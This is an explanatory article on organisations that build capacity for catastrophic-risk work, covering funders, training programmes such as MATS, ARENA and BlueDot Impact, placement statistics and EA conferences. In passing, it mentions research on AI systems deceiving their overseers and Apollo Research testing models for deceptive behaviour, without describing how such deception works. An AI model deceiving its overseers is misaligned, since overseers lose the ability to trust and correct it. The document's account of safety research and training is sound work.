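# Capacity-building organisations for catastrophic-risk work and the institutions of effective altruism

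## What capacity building is and who does it

In work on global catastrophic risks, capacity building means adding to the people, skills, money or institutions available to reduce those risks. Capacity-building organisations run courses and fellowships, hold conferences, support student groups, provide offices, advise people on careers and make grants. They mostly leave the research, engineering and policy-making to others. Many grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.

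A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe or irreversible harm to people across the world. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy, and concentrates on dangers from advanced AI and bioengineering. A 2022 US statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, applies the term to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, pandemics and emerging technologies. The statute uses a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that would end in human extinction, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

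Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. It took shape in the late 2000s, drawing heavily on the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and got its name in 2011, when two Oxford charities needed a title for their umbrella body. Its adherents try to give equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, however distant the person, and many extend this to animals and future generations. They choose among causes before choosing among charities, by asking how large each problem is, how far extra resources would go towards solving it, and how much attention it already gets. Some work on global health, some on farm animal welfare, and some on catastrophic risks such as pandemics and AI, where the possible harm is enormous and few people work on preventing it. Many other people who work on these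 risks accept none of this philosophy.

### Where direct work ends

Direct work is research, policy or engineering whose immediate purpose is to reduce a risk. An engineer who designs a better respirator is doing direct work, and so is an official who drafts rules for the sale of synthetic DNA. The person who runs the summer school where they both first learned about pandemics is building capacity.

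Coefficient Giving describes capacity building in a standing call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. ("Transformative" AI would change civilisation at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.) The funder wants projects that bring new people into the work, support people already in it, or add to public discussion of the subject. It will pay for training programmes, events, meetup groups, books, videos, career advice, discussion platforms and office space. It says it is unlikely to fund an academic lab's research through this call, though it might fund a training programme the lab hosts, and it concedes that "the line can be fuzzy".

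One way to distinguish capacity building from direct work is to count the steps between the work and its impact. Members of the effective altruism movement often use "meta" for capacity building and some related research. In *What is meta Effective Altruism?*, Vaidehi Agarwalla (2021) placed such work "at least one step removed from direct impact". *EA Meta is important* uses the same idea and gives an example from global health. A charity that helps countries screen pregnant women for syphilis and treat them with penicillin does direct work, and meta work is at least one level above that.

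The counting doesn't work for catastrophic risks. A commenter on Agarwalla's post objected that almost all good effects arrive indirectly. Lobbying helps only if it changes a policy and the policy then changes behaviour, and research on existential risk also depends on other people acting on it. The objection is sound, because a paper on how to detect deception in an AI system prevents nothing until a developer uses the method. It works better to ask what the work produces. Direct work produces a finding, a tool or a rule that bears on the risk, while capacity building produces a person able to do such work, or the money, skills or institutions that the person needs.

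The case for funding capacity building is that so few people work on catastrophic risks that an hour spent bringing in or equipping others may achieve more than an hour of direct work. In *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

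Public advocacy aims instead to change what voters, companies or governments decide. A campaign for a law on AI developers succeeds if the law passes, even if it leaves nobody better able to work on catastrophic risks, which is the purpose of capacity building. Communications projects can serve either aim. 80,000 Hours counts its own podcast as fieldbuilding, along with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop, because people often first encounter the topic through projects like these. But the same video may send one viewer to a course and another to a petition, so it is probably fairest to classify it by what its makers ask the audience to do next. Direct policy work can also recruit people. 80,000 Hours thinks SB-1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, was likely many policymakers' first encounter with the core questions of AI governance.

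Charities were already using the phrase "capacity building" in another sense. *What is Capacity Building?*, by the National Council of Nonprofits, defines it as "whatever is needed to bring a nonprofit to the next level" of maturity in its operations, programmes, finances or organisation. Typical projects are a succession plan for the director, new technology or better recruitment of volunteers. These projects benefit one organisation, whereas capacity building in catastrophic-risk work benefits the whole pool of people and institutions on which many organisations draw. If a charity trains a manager and she leaves for another charity, the first charity loses its investment, but a funder that paid for her training to reduce pandemic risk loses nothing, provided that her new employer works on pandemics.

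### Fields and movements

Field-building is capacity building for one subject, such as AI safety, whatever its members' wider moral views. An AI safety bootcamp succeeds if its participants can do the work afterwards, whether they are utilitarians, Catholics or people worried about their own children. Movement-building is capacity building for a set of shared principles, here those of effective altruism. An introductory course on effective altruism succeeds if participants make a habit of asking where their help would do the most good, even if they then choose to work on malaria rather than catastrophic risks.

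Field-building predates effective altruism. *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 35 fields of social change, including tobacco cessation, hospice care and bail reform. It defines a field as the individuals and organisations working on a common social problem, often with a shared body of knowledge, and says that people can build one by strengthening its organisations or the connections between them. Funding AI safety workshops and shared offices closely fits the idea of strengthening connections.

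The clearest example of a movement-builder is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), its chief executive, Zach Robinson, insisted that effective altruism is bigger than any one cause and listed AI safety among the things it should not be equated with. *Principles- and cause-first movement building*, on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes a halfway position, in which organisers work inside the movement but emphasise the cause they think most important. These terms are used loosely. Agarwalla, for example, classed field-building as a type of movement-building, which makes sense only if the fields are the ones the movement cares about.

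Over the past few years, capacity-building effort has shifted from the effective altruism movement towards the field of catastrophic-risk work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, noted in *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* that the team making these grants used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Asya Bergal, who works on that team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that before 2023 many more of the people now doing valuable AI safety work came in through effective altruism, and that newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. William MacAskill observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.

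Some in the movement want to push the shift further. *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (Koehler 2023) sets out considerations on a proposal to put more of the community's resources into particular fields and less into the community itself. The same month, a student organiser reported in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that AI safety programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drawn about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar publicity. The organiser acknowledged that applications are a long way from careers, and added that many of the people likely to matter most had found effective altruism first and AI later. A commenter worried about what would be left of the movement if the case for AI safety looked overblown in ten years. The disagreement depends on how confident one is that the chosen field will stay important,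 since people recruited to work on it are valuable for as long as it does. People recruited to the wider movement can in principle move on to the next problem, but fewer of them may have the skills that any one problem needs.

### Four hard cases

Some organisations do both capacity building and direct work, so the label "capacity building" has to apply to activities rather than whole organisations.

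MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley, California, trains newcomers to AI safety by having them do research under experienced mentors, and fellows publish papers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, told Bergal in an interview that MATS and Redwood represent two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He credited MATS with a part in "a huge amount of AI safety research". The papers are direct work, but MATS also builds capacity by training researchers. The fellowship as a whole counts as capacity building as long as its organisers choose people for what they could do afterwards. If they chose people only for the papers they would produce, the fellowship would be direct work, like a laboratory that hires on short contracts. Evaluators need to assess the papers and the training separately, or they will count the same paper twice, once as the fellowship's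 output and again as proof that it launched a career.

An online forum is easier to classify. Coefficient Giving says it will fund discussion platforms, and Agarwalla lists the EA Forum as community infrastructure. Running the site, moderating it and keeping it searchable all build capacity. A post on the site may instead be research, just as it would be in a journal, if it contains a new argument about how an AI system could deceive its overseers. The forum contributes by getting that argument to readers sooner, or to readers who would otherwise never have seen it.

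Subsidised office space is harder to classify. Constellation, also in Berkeley, hosts organisations and individuals who work on AI safety. Many tenants already do direct work, so giving them cheap desks adds no one to the field. If a research institute paid the same rent from its own grant, it would count as a research cost. The subsidy builds capacity only through what tenants gain beyond the desk, chiefly the people they meet there. There is some testimony that this happens. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, told Bergal that the chance to visit Constellation was one of the things that mattered most to his career. Constellation also runs fellowships and workshops in the building, which are capacity building on any definition.

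Schemes that place experts in government can be hard to separate from direct work and advocacy. 80,000 Hours recommends the fellowships of Horizon, which places people with technical expertise in American policy jobs, and of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which runs a three-month programme for people seeking policy roles. Selecting and preparing the fellows is capacity building, but a fellow who drafts a rule on AI in a government office is doing direct work, even if a charity pays the salary. Whether the scheme is also advocacy depends on who decides what the fellow recommends. The scheme adds to the government's skills if the host office sets the tasks and the fellow gives an honest expert opinion, but it would be better described as lobbying if the sponsor picks fellows for their position on a bill and expects them to promote that position.

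### Who pays, who trains and who hires

Capacity building involves six kinds of party, listed below. Money moves down the list, and people move from programmes to employers, though hardly any organisation has only one of these roles.

| Party | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Supplies the money | Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
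| Large funder | Employs staff to find and investigate projects and direct grants to them | Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures and other donors |
| Intermediary | Receives money from donors and decides which projects get it | The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects; Kairos, which passes money to university AI safety groups |
| Programme | Recruits, trains, advises or hosts people | BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety; MATS, which runs research fellowships |
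| Participant | Learns, meets people, then looks for a job or starts an organisation | A student on a BlueDot course; a MATS fellow |
| Employer | Pays people to do direct work | Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; government agencies |

Coefficient Giving is technically an intermediary too, since it gives away other people's money, but it has its own row because of its size. Its capacity-building team of 11 people gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal, and the largest recipients included MATS, CEA, Constellation, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who support projects one level removed from direct impact, is far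 smaller. It received 101 applications in its first round in 2023 and gave a total of $686,580 to six of them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, passed through most of the rows. In his first week at university, in 2015, somebody gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him begin safety research alongside his doctorate. He joined MATS in early 2023, decided there that nobody was testing models for what he considered the biggest problem, and started Apollo with philanthropic money. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Bergal says she cherry-picked the people she interviewed, so his story illustrates the route but doesn't show how many others complete it.

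Some participants stay in capacity building. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent its organisers a document on how he would improve it, and now directs the programme. Catherine Brewer went from Oxford's EA group through two research fellowships to a job at Coefficient Giving, where she works on grants for AI governance. Coefficient Giving pays for many fellowships and also hires from them. Its other AI teams support technical research and policy work, so a person may train on one of its grants and later be paid from another.

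## Training and career programmes

Programmes for people who want to work on catastrophic risks range from a free 90-minute online course to a year of paid research. The shorter programmes accept large numbers of people and help them decide whether the work suits them. The longer ones accept about one applicant in twenty or fewer, and employers treat them as a trial for a job.

### The main forms of support

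Introductory courses are for people who may know almost nothing about the subject. BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses in AI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. The organisation reports more than 10,000 alumni.

Technical bootcamps teach skills to people who have already decided to work in the field. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, lasts five weeks in London. Participants code in pairs, studying neural networks, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and ways of testing what models can do, then spend the last week on a project. ML4Good (2026) runs bootcamps of about nine days for people who have finished a course like BlueDot's and want help getting a fellowship or a job.

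A mentored research fellowship pays people to work full time on a research project under an experienced researcher, usually for about three months. MATS is the largest such fellowship in AI safety. GovAI, a London institute that studies how to govern AI, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington and hosts visiting researchers for a year.

Policy placements, such as the Horizon fellowship, put people with technical knowledge inside public institutions. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), some of its year-long visitors went on secondment to the British technology ministry and the OECD. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't understand how government works. Placements are a good way to teach this because much of the knowledge is tacit and has to be learned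 on the job.

One-to-one career advice takes far less of a person's time. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, has given free advice since 2011 and now concentrates on AI. Its one-to-one sessions are mainly for graduates aged 20 to 40. The charity compares careers by the good they do immediately, the position they leave someone in later, and how well they suit the person. It also tells people to ask who would do a job if they didn't, because a candidate who displaces an equally good one adds little.

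An adviser's contribution is hard to isolate. Someone who books a session has probably been reading about careers already, and may later take a course and win a fellowship. If they then get a job, three organisations can list it among their results. 80,000 Hours has slightly better evidence for its headhunting, in which it suggests candidates to employers. It reported that in 15 cases the employer hired somebody "who they weren't otherwise exploring". The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found no other organisation that came close to addressing whom the employer would have hired instead. However, the 15 cases don't show that the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse.

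Transition grants fund the time people need to move into the field. BlueDot Impact gives $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to do this, and Coefficient Giving also supports students and professionals who are changing career. A grant probably suits a mid-career engineer who knows what to work on but can't support a family on a fellow's stipend. It doesn't provide a mentor, so the funder has to judge in advance whether the person can work alone.

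### From application to first job at MATS

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest until then. That autumn, MATS began running three cohorts a year (MATS 2026).

Applications for the MATS cohort that begins on 19 January 2027 closed in early September. Applicants describe their background, write two long answers and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They also choose one or more of seven tracks, which include theory, policy, security and biosecurity. Applicants to the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models, may then have to take tests of research judgement and programming. The programming test takes three to five hours.

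Successful applicants next choose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set a work test, and rank the applicants they want. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences and sends offers in November.

The arithmetic behind the selection is known for summer 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) records 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, or roughly one offer for every 18 applicants. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short. It then graded the rest, and applicants to the empirical track received this score:

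score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent, so mathematics accounted for only 7 per cent of the total score. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. An otherwise perfect candidate from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the total score. About 600 applicants went through to the mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants may not use a language model to write their answers unless a form explicitly allows it.

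Fellows in the coming cohort will spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. They will receive a $19,200 stipend, up to $24,000 of computing, and free housing, food and travel. How they get a project depends on the stream. In the one run by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, mentors pitch ideas at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences, and start work on their projects in week two.

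Biosecurity became a separate track in autumn 2026. One stream studied physical defences against engineered pathogens, including how to stockpile or improvise protective equipment and how to build shelters quickly. Its mentors wanted fellows who would call companies and build prototypes. Another stream used mathematical models to compare the cost-effectiveness of early detection, medical countermeasures and other ways to limit pandemics, including pandemics started with the help of AI. The cohort finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know what jobs its fellows will take.

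Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows have traditionally written a research plan midway through and presented their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides on the basis of the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation (MATS 2026). About three-quarters of fellows continue. Because the extension is much longer than the original fellowship, it accounts for about 60 per cent of fellows' total time at MATS.

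By then a fellow may have a paper, and will certainly have someone who can describe how they work. Employers told MATS that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, was better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS (2026) analysed a survey of its alumni from the previous year, in which 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.

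### What programmes report about their graduates

The figures below are the latest for four programmes, but each programme measures employment differently, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them.

| Programme | Applications and places | Cost per participant | Later employment | Who was followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2,210 applications and about 120 offers, summer 2026 | $40,800 for each additional fellow, according to Kidd | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency or security | Alumni from before 2026; no response rate given with the figure |
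| GovAI, three-month fellowships | 18,000 applications and 81 fellows, 2025 | Not separated from total spending of $11.9 million | About 60% hold a longer-term role in AI governance | Alumni one year after the fellowship; no response rate given |
| ARENA | 571 applications and 26 finishers, mid-2026 | Roughly $12,000, estimated from a grant | 6 of 26 had a full-time AI safety job to go to | All 26, on the last day |
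| BlueDot Impact, AI and biosecurity courses | More than 10,000 alumni | No figure per person | 25% "land impactful roles" within six months | No number followed up and no definition of the roles |

GovAI's 60 per cent looks worse than MATS's 75 per cent, but it is the stricter measure. It leaves out graduates who went on to further study, took temporary posts or found jobs in AI safety outside governance. GovAI also had by far the most competition for places, with about 220 applications for each, although one person may have applied to several of the year's three cohorts. (The director's introduction to the same annual report gives 74 fellows rather than 81.)

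The best-documented figure from MATS is an older one, from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which had ended the previous summer (MATS, 2024). Of the 72 people who replied, 78 per cent said they were working on alignment. This included 49 per cent who had jobs or internships and 29 per cent who were doing independent research, a category that can include someone living on a short grant. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

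More recently, MATS reported 80 per cent for alumni from before 2025, and it now reports 75 per cent for alumni from before 2026. The newest graduates may have had less time to find work, or jobs may have become scarcer, but outsiders cannot tell which without separate figures for each year.

ARENA (2026) surveyed its 26 participants before the course and again on the final day. All of them responded, but there was no later follow-up. The six participants with jobs had all received their offers before the course began, so those offers can't be attributed to it. Six others were in the middle of a hiring process, and two of those processes had come about because the participant was in the building. Participants' ratings of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and they guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks.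 Five weeks of full-time teaching could quite plausibly have this effect, but self-ratings are a much less reliable measure of skill than a test.

The cost of ARENA is my least certain figure in the table.

 

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, about $1 million at the time. If that money paid for the three courses that ARENA and its later reports describe, with 28, 27 and 29 participants, it comes to about $12,000 per participant. The true figure would be higher if ARENA had other income, and lower if part of the grant went to other work. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, gave the estimate for that programme while raising money for 2026. The stipend and computing budget now come to $43,200 before housing and meals, so his estimate could still hold only if many fellows leave much of their computing budget unspent.

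BlueDot Impact's claim is the hardest to interpret. If 25 per cent of its 10,000 alumni are in "impactful roles", that is 2,500 people, yet its head, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. BlueDot's graduates are very unlikely to hold nearly all of those jobs, so either "impactful roles" covers much more than full-time AI safety work or the 25 per cent refers to a smaller group of graduates.

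Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one published a full cost per outcome. LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, reported that 90 per cent of its alumni work in the field, but it gave this figure only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. Kidd replied that the camp did so because it had struggled to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may well reassure Coefficient Giving, but applicants and smaller donors cannot see the results.

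### How selection inflates the figures

Programmes that choose the strongest applicants will report good results even if they teach nothing. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, 70 of whom would have found work in AI safety anyway, and helps another 10 find it. It can report that 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field, although it changed the outcome for only 10 people. A less selective course might admit 100 people, 10 of whom would have found such work anyway, and help another 20 find it. Its placement rate would be only 30 per cent, but it would have helped twice as many people find work in the field as the fellowship did.

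There are signs that training programmes admit some people who would have entered the field without them. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. Motivation alone doesn't get people hired, so the survey answer is at most suggestive. ARENA's intake is stronger evidence, because 8 of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or another fellowship, and a survey two years later would probably find most of them still in the field.

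The outside assessors of AI Safety Camp also noted that its alumni were already interested in AI safety when they applied. Surveys add a further bias, since people who have left a field have little reason to respond. In its analysis of its 2025 survey, MATS warns that the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful.

Kidd replies that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argues that these applicants would take a better option, such as a job at a leading safety organisation, if they had one. This is a reasonable aim for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years, when having a researcher start a year earlier may matter a great deal. A placement rate does not measure speed, but the 2024 survey included a question about it. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought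 a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and programmes already have the scores needed to do this. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and seeks someone who can estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor.

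### Too few jobs and mentors

Fellowships may be training more junior researchers than the field can hire. In a review of hiring needs cited by Thomas-Walters, Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. That is close to Erwan's estimate of the field's full-time workforce. Some people complete more than one fellowship and others go back to a degree, but even if only half of graduates looked for jobs, the field would have to grow by at least a third in a year to employ them.

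The employers MATS interviewed described a shortage of senior people. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with money to hire wait for candidates who need little supervision. AI tools may make this worse. Beginners often accept badly designed AI-written code where experienced engineers notice the problems, and employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. These are impressions from 23 conversations, few of them about governance. However, MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the shortage of senior ones.

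Fellowships draw on the same pool of senior researchers, though perhaps less than it appears. If each of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 met individually with a mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks, the meetings took 1,440 hours, which is less than one person's working year. Reading drafts, choosing applicants and supervising extensions take additional time. An employer who hires a junior researcher has to provide supervision for years.

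Defenders of the programmes also point out that fellowships make hiring easier. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months can tell an employer things that an interview would not reveal. Some employers wanted longer fellowships, to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others would have preferred four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates. Either approach improves the match between people and posts, but not every such match should be counted as an addition to the field. Where several capable graduates compete for one job, training another adds only as much as the person hired is better than the runner-up.

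Another response is to train people for hard-to-fill jobs. Żurek lists senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers among the shortages. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and planned a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. GovAI opened a track in its 2026 summer fellowship for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work. These programmes address the objection more directly than another cohort of junior researchers would, but it is too soon to judge their results.

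Graduates can also create jobs. MATS says that around 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, including Apollo Research. BlueDot Impact argues in *Startup studio* that the AI safety workforce must grow from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It has begun recruiting founders, starting with a project on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. But 100,000 is an estimate of how many people the world needs, not how many anyone will pay. Until funders or governments create the posts, the shortage of jobs remains a much stronger objection to programmes for junior technical researchers than to those that produce founders, managers or civil servants.

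### Graduates who join AI companies

Some graduates go to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which build the systems they were worried about. The programmes make this easy. Researchers from all three companies mentor MATS fellows, and those in the Anthropic stream often move on to safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where its 2025 fellows found influential roles. Because the skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for general AI development, it selects applicants partly by how likely they are to pursue safety instead.

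Few graduates appear to work directly on capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4 per cent) chose that description. MATS later listed three alumni of its early programmes who did such work, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. One of the two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", so the boundary between alignment and capabilities work isn't always clear.

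In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, some 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Clay also reported that most of those still in AI safety were at non-profits. The data came from LinkedIn and covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and Clay made quick judgements about what counted as safety work. MATS's 2025 survey does not give a usable figure. Its tables place between 50 and 100 per cent of each cohort at a frontier company but also nearly everyone at an AI safety organisation, and the accompanying summary gives different numbers.

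The low figures leave out people on the companies' safety teams, whom critics may also have in mind. The usual defence is that someone has to make these systems safer from the inside. MATS's interviews support part of this defence. Engineers who build safety measures into a product have to avoid making it worse at everything else, and nobody can study that properly from outside the company. But the same interviews found that companies fill those jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. Former fellows have a better chance of getting research posts, and much safety research can also be done at a non-profit or a university.

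People also disagree about whether work by a safety team always reduces the risk. Kidd acknowledges serious disagreement over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved, but also more useful and so easier to sell. Much depends on who would have taken the job otherwise. A graduate who replaces an equally able person with no interest in safety may do some good even in an ordinary engineering team, but one who lets the company expand faster may do harm. Programmes could make the question easier to answer by reporting each graduate's team as well as their employer, and by asking again a few years later, because people can move from safety to product work without changing companies.

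## Community building through groups, conferences and shared places

Community building creates ties between people, and with them shared norms, information and trust. Training produces skills, which people keep even if those ties lapse. Someone who completes ARENA can still run tests on a language model after losing touch with everyone on the course, whereas most of what people gain from a conference depends on keeping the contacts they made there. A tie may be as slight as knowing whom to email about the screening of synthetic DNA. Norms include publishing one's mistakes and giving away a tenth of one's income. The information is often about jobs, grants or unpublished research, and trust lets an employer act on a colleague's recommendation without assessing the candidate from scratch.

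Many programmes both teach skills and build professional connections. A MATS fellow, for example, may learn to run experiments and leave with a mentor's reference. Student groups, conferences, forums and shared buildings teach less and depend more on who turns up. Their results are also harder to measure, because the benefit may be a conversation that leads to a job two years later.

### Student and city groups

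Students usually enter a university group through an introductory "fellowship", which, unlike a MATS fellowship, is an unpaid reading group. Over six to eight weeks, a handful of students read a few articles a week and meet to discuss them with a more experienced member. Some of those who stay lead the next round of discussions, apply to conferences or seek career advice. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 900 students finished such fellowships in 2025 at groups in CEA's two support schemes. One scheme serves many universities, and the other is a pilot at selected ones, including Stanford, where CEA revived the local group.

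City and national groups are mostly for people who already have jobs. They hold talks, dinners and discussion evenings, and CEA's Community Building Grants pay some of the organisers. Paying organisers mainly helps with continuity, since volunteers move away and student leaders graduate. It is difficult to tell whether it does much more. Li and colleagues left these grants out of their count of the movement's growth, partly because the data were poor. The grants start at different times of year, and organisers report on the previous year's activity.

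### EA Global and EAGx

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs three EA Global conferences a year, which in 2026 took place in San Francisco, London and New York. Applicants use one form for the whole year. According to CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, community members organise the smaller EAGx conferences, on the model of TEDx. They choose the speakers and attendees, while CEA contributes money and its event app. Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences* lists six EAGx events between August and November 2026, from Berkeley to Singapore, and smaller summits in cities such as Lusaka, Istanbul and Paris.

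The organisers care more about one-to-one meetings than about the talks, though talks take up much of the programme. Each attendee writes a profile in the app, saying what they do, what they want to discuss and what help they can offer, then invites others to meet at a set time and place. A biology student might ask a biosecurity researcher which laboratories to apply to.

*EA Global admissions bar* describes how CEA's events staff choose attendees. One person reads each application, and one or two more look at borderline cases. They assess whether the applicant understands effective altruism's main ideas and is in a position to act on them. A molecular biologist finishing a doctorate and unsure whether to work on alternative proteins or biosecurity would probably get in, but an applicant who writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation probably wouldn't. Since 2024, the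 staff have required less knowledge of effective altruism from people with long experience in a relevant field.

| Year | Applicants | Share approved | Average cost per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% | Not given |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% | About $2,000 |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% | About $2,000 |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% | About $1,600 |

The high approval rate surprised many readers of the post. One asked why CEA doesn't admit everyone, since it turns away only 16 per cent of applicants and believes that its reputation for selectiveness puts good people off. The staff replied that open admission would attract many more unsuitable applicants, making chance conversations worse and leading senior people to stop coming. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about who would apply, which CEA could test by opening one event to everyone. CEA is also stricter with beginners than the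 average suggests. It accepted only about half of the first-time undergraduate applicants to its 2025 San Francisco Bay Area conference.

Some people also can't afford to attend. The events staff counted 216 who cancelled their tickets for this reason in one year. The default ticket costs $500, though students and jobseekers can ask for a free one. Ticket sales covered only about 16 per cent of the budget in 2024.

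Donors pay most of the remaining cost of EA Global conferences. According to *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023), by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), each conference in 2022 and 2023 cost between $2 million and $3.6 million, excluding salaries and other overheads, which would add about a quarter. Few venues can hold 1,500 people, and most insist on their own caterers, who charge high prices so that the room hire looks cheap. CEA expected to spend $550,000 on three meals and a few snacks for the 2023 Boston conference. Audiovisual companies charged $1,000 to rent one laptop for a week. CEA has since cut meals, recorded fewer talks and looked for cheaper venues.

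EAGx events cost far less, at $300 to $900 a head in the same period. *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* gives figures between $382 and $452 a head over three years, excluding travel support. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports that the Dutch conference had improved on every metric since 2022 but had no confirmed funding for 2026 or 2027.

EA Global drew 2,943 different people in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before. The London conference that June was the largest so far, with 1,596 people. In *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), its programme lead put the net cost at about $850 per attendee. That figure probably deducts ticket income, so it may exaggerate the fall from $1,600. The programme lead also estimated that more than 10,000 meetings took place. If all of them were one-to-one, each attendee had about 12 or 13 on average, at a net cost of up to $136 per meeting.

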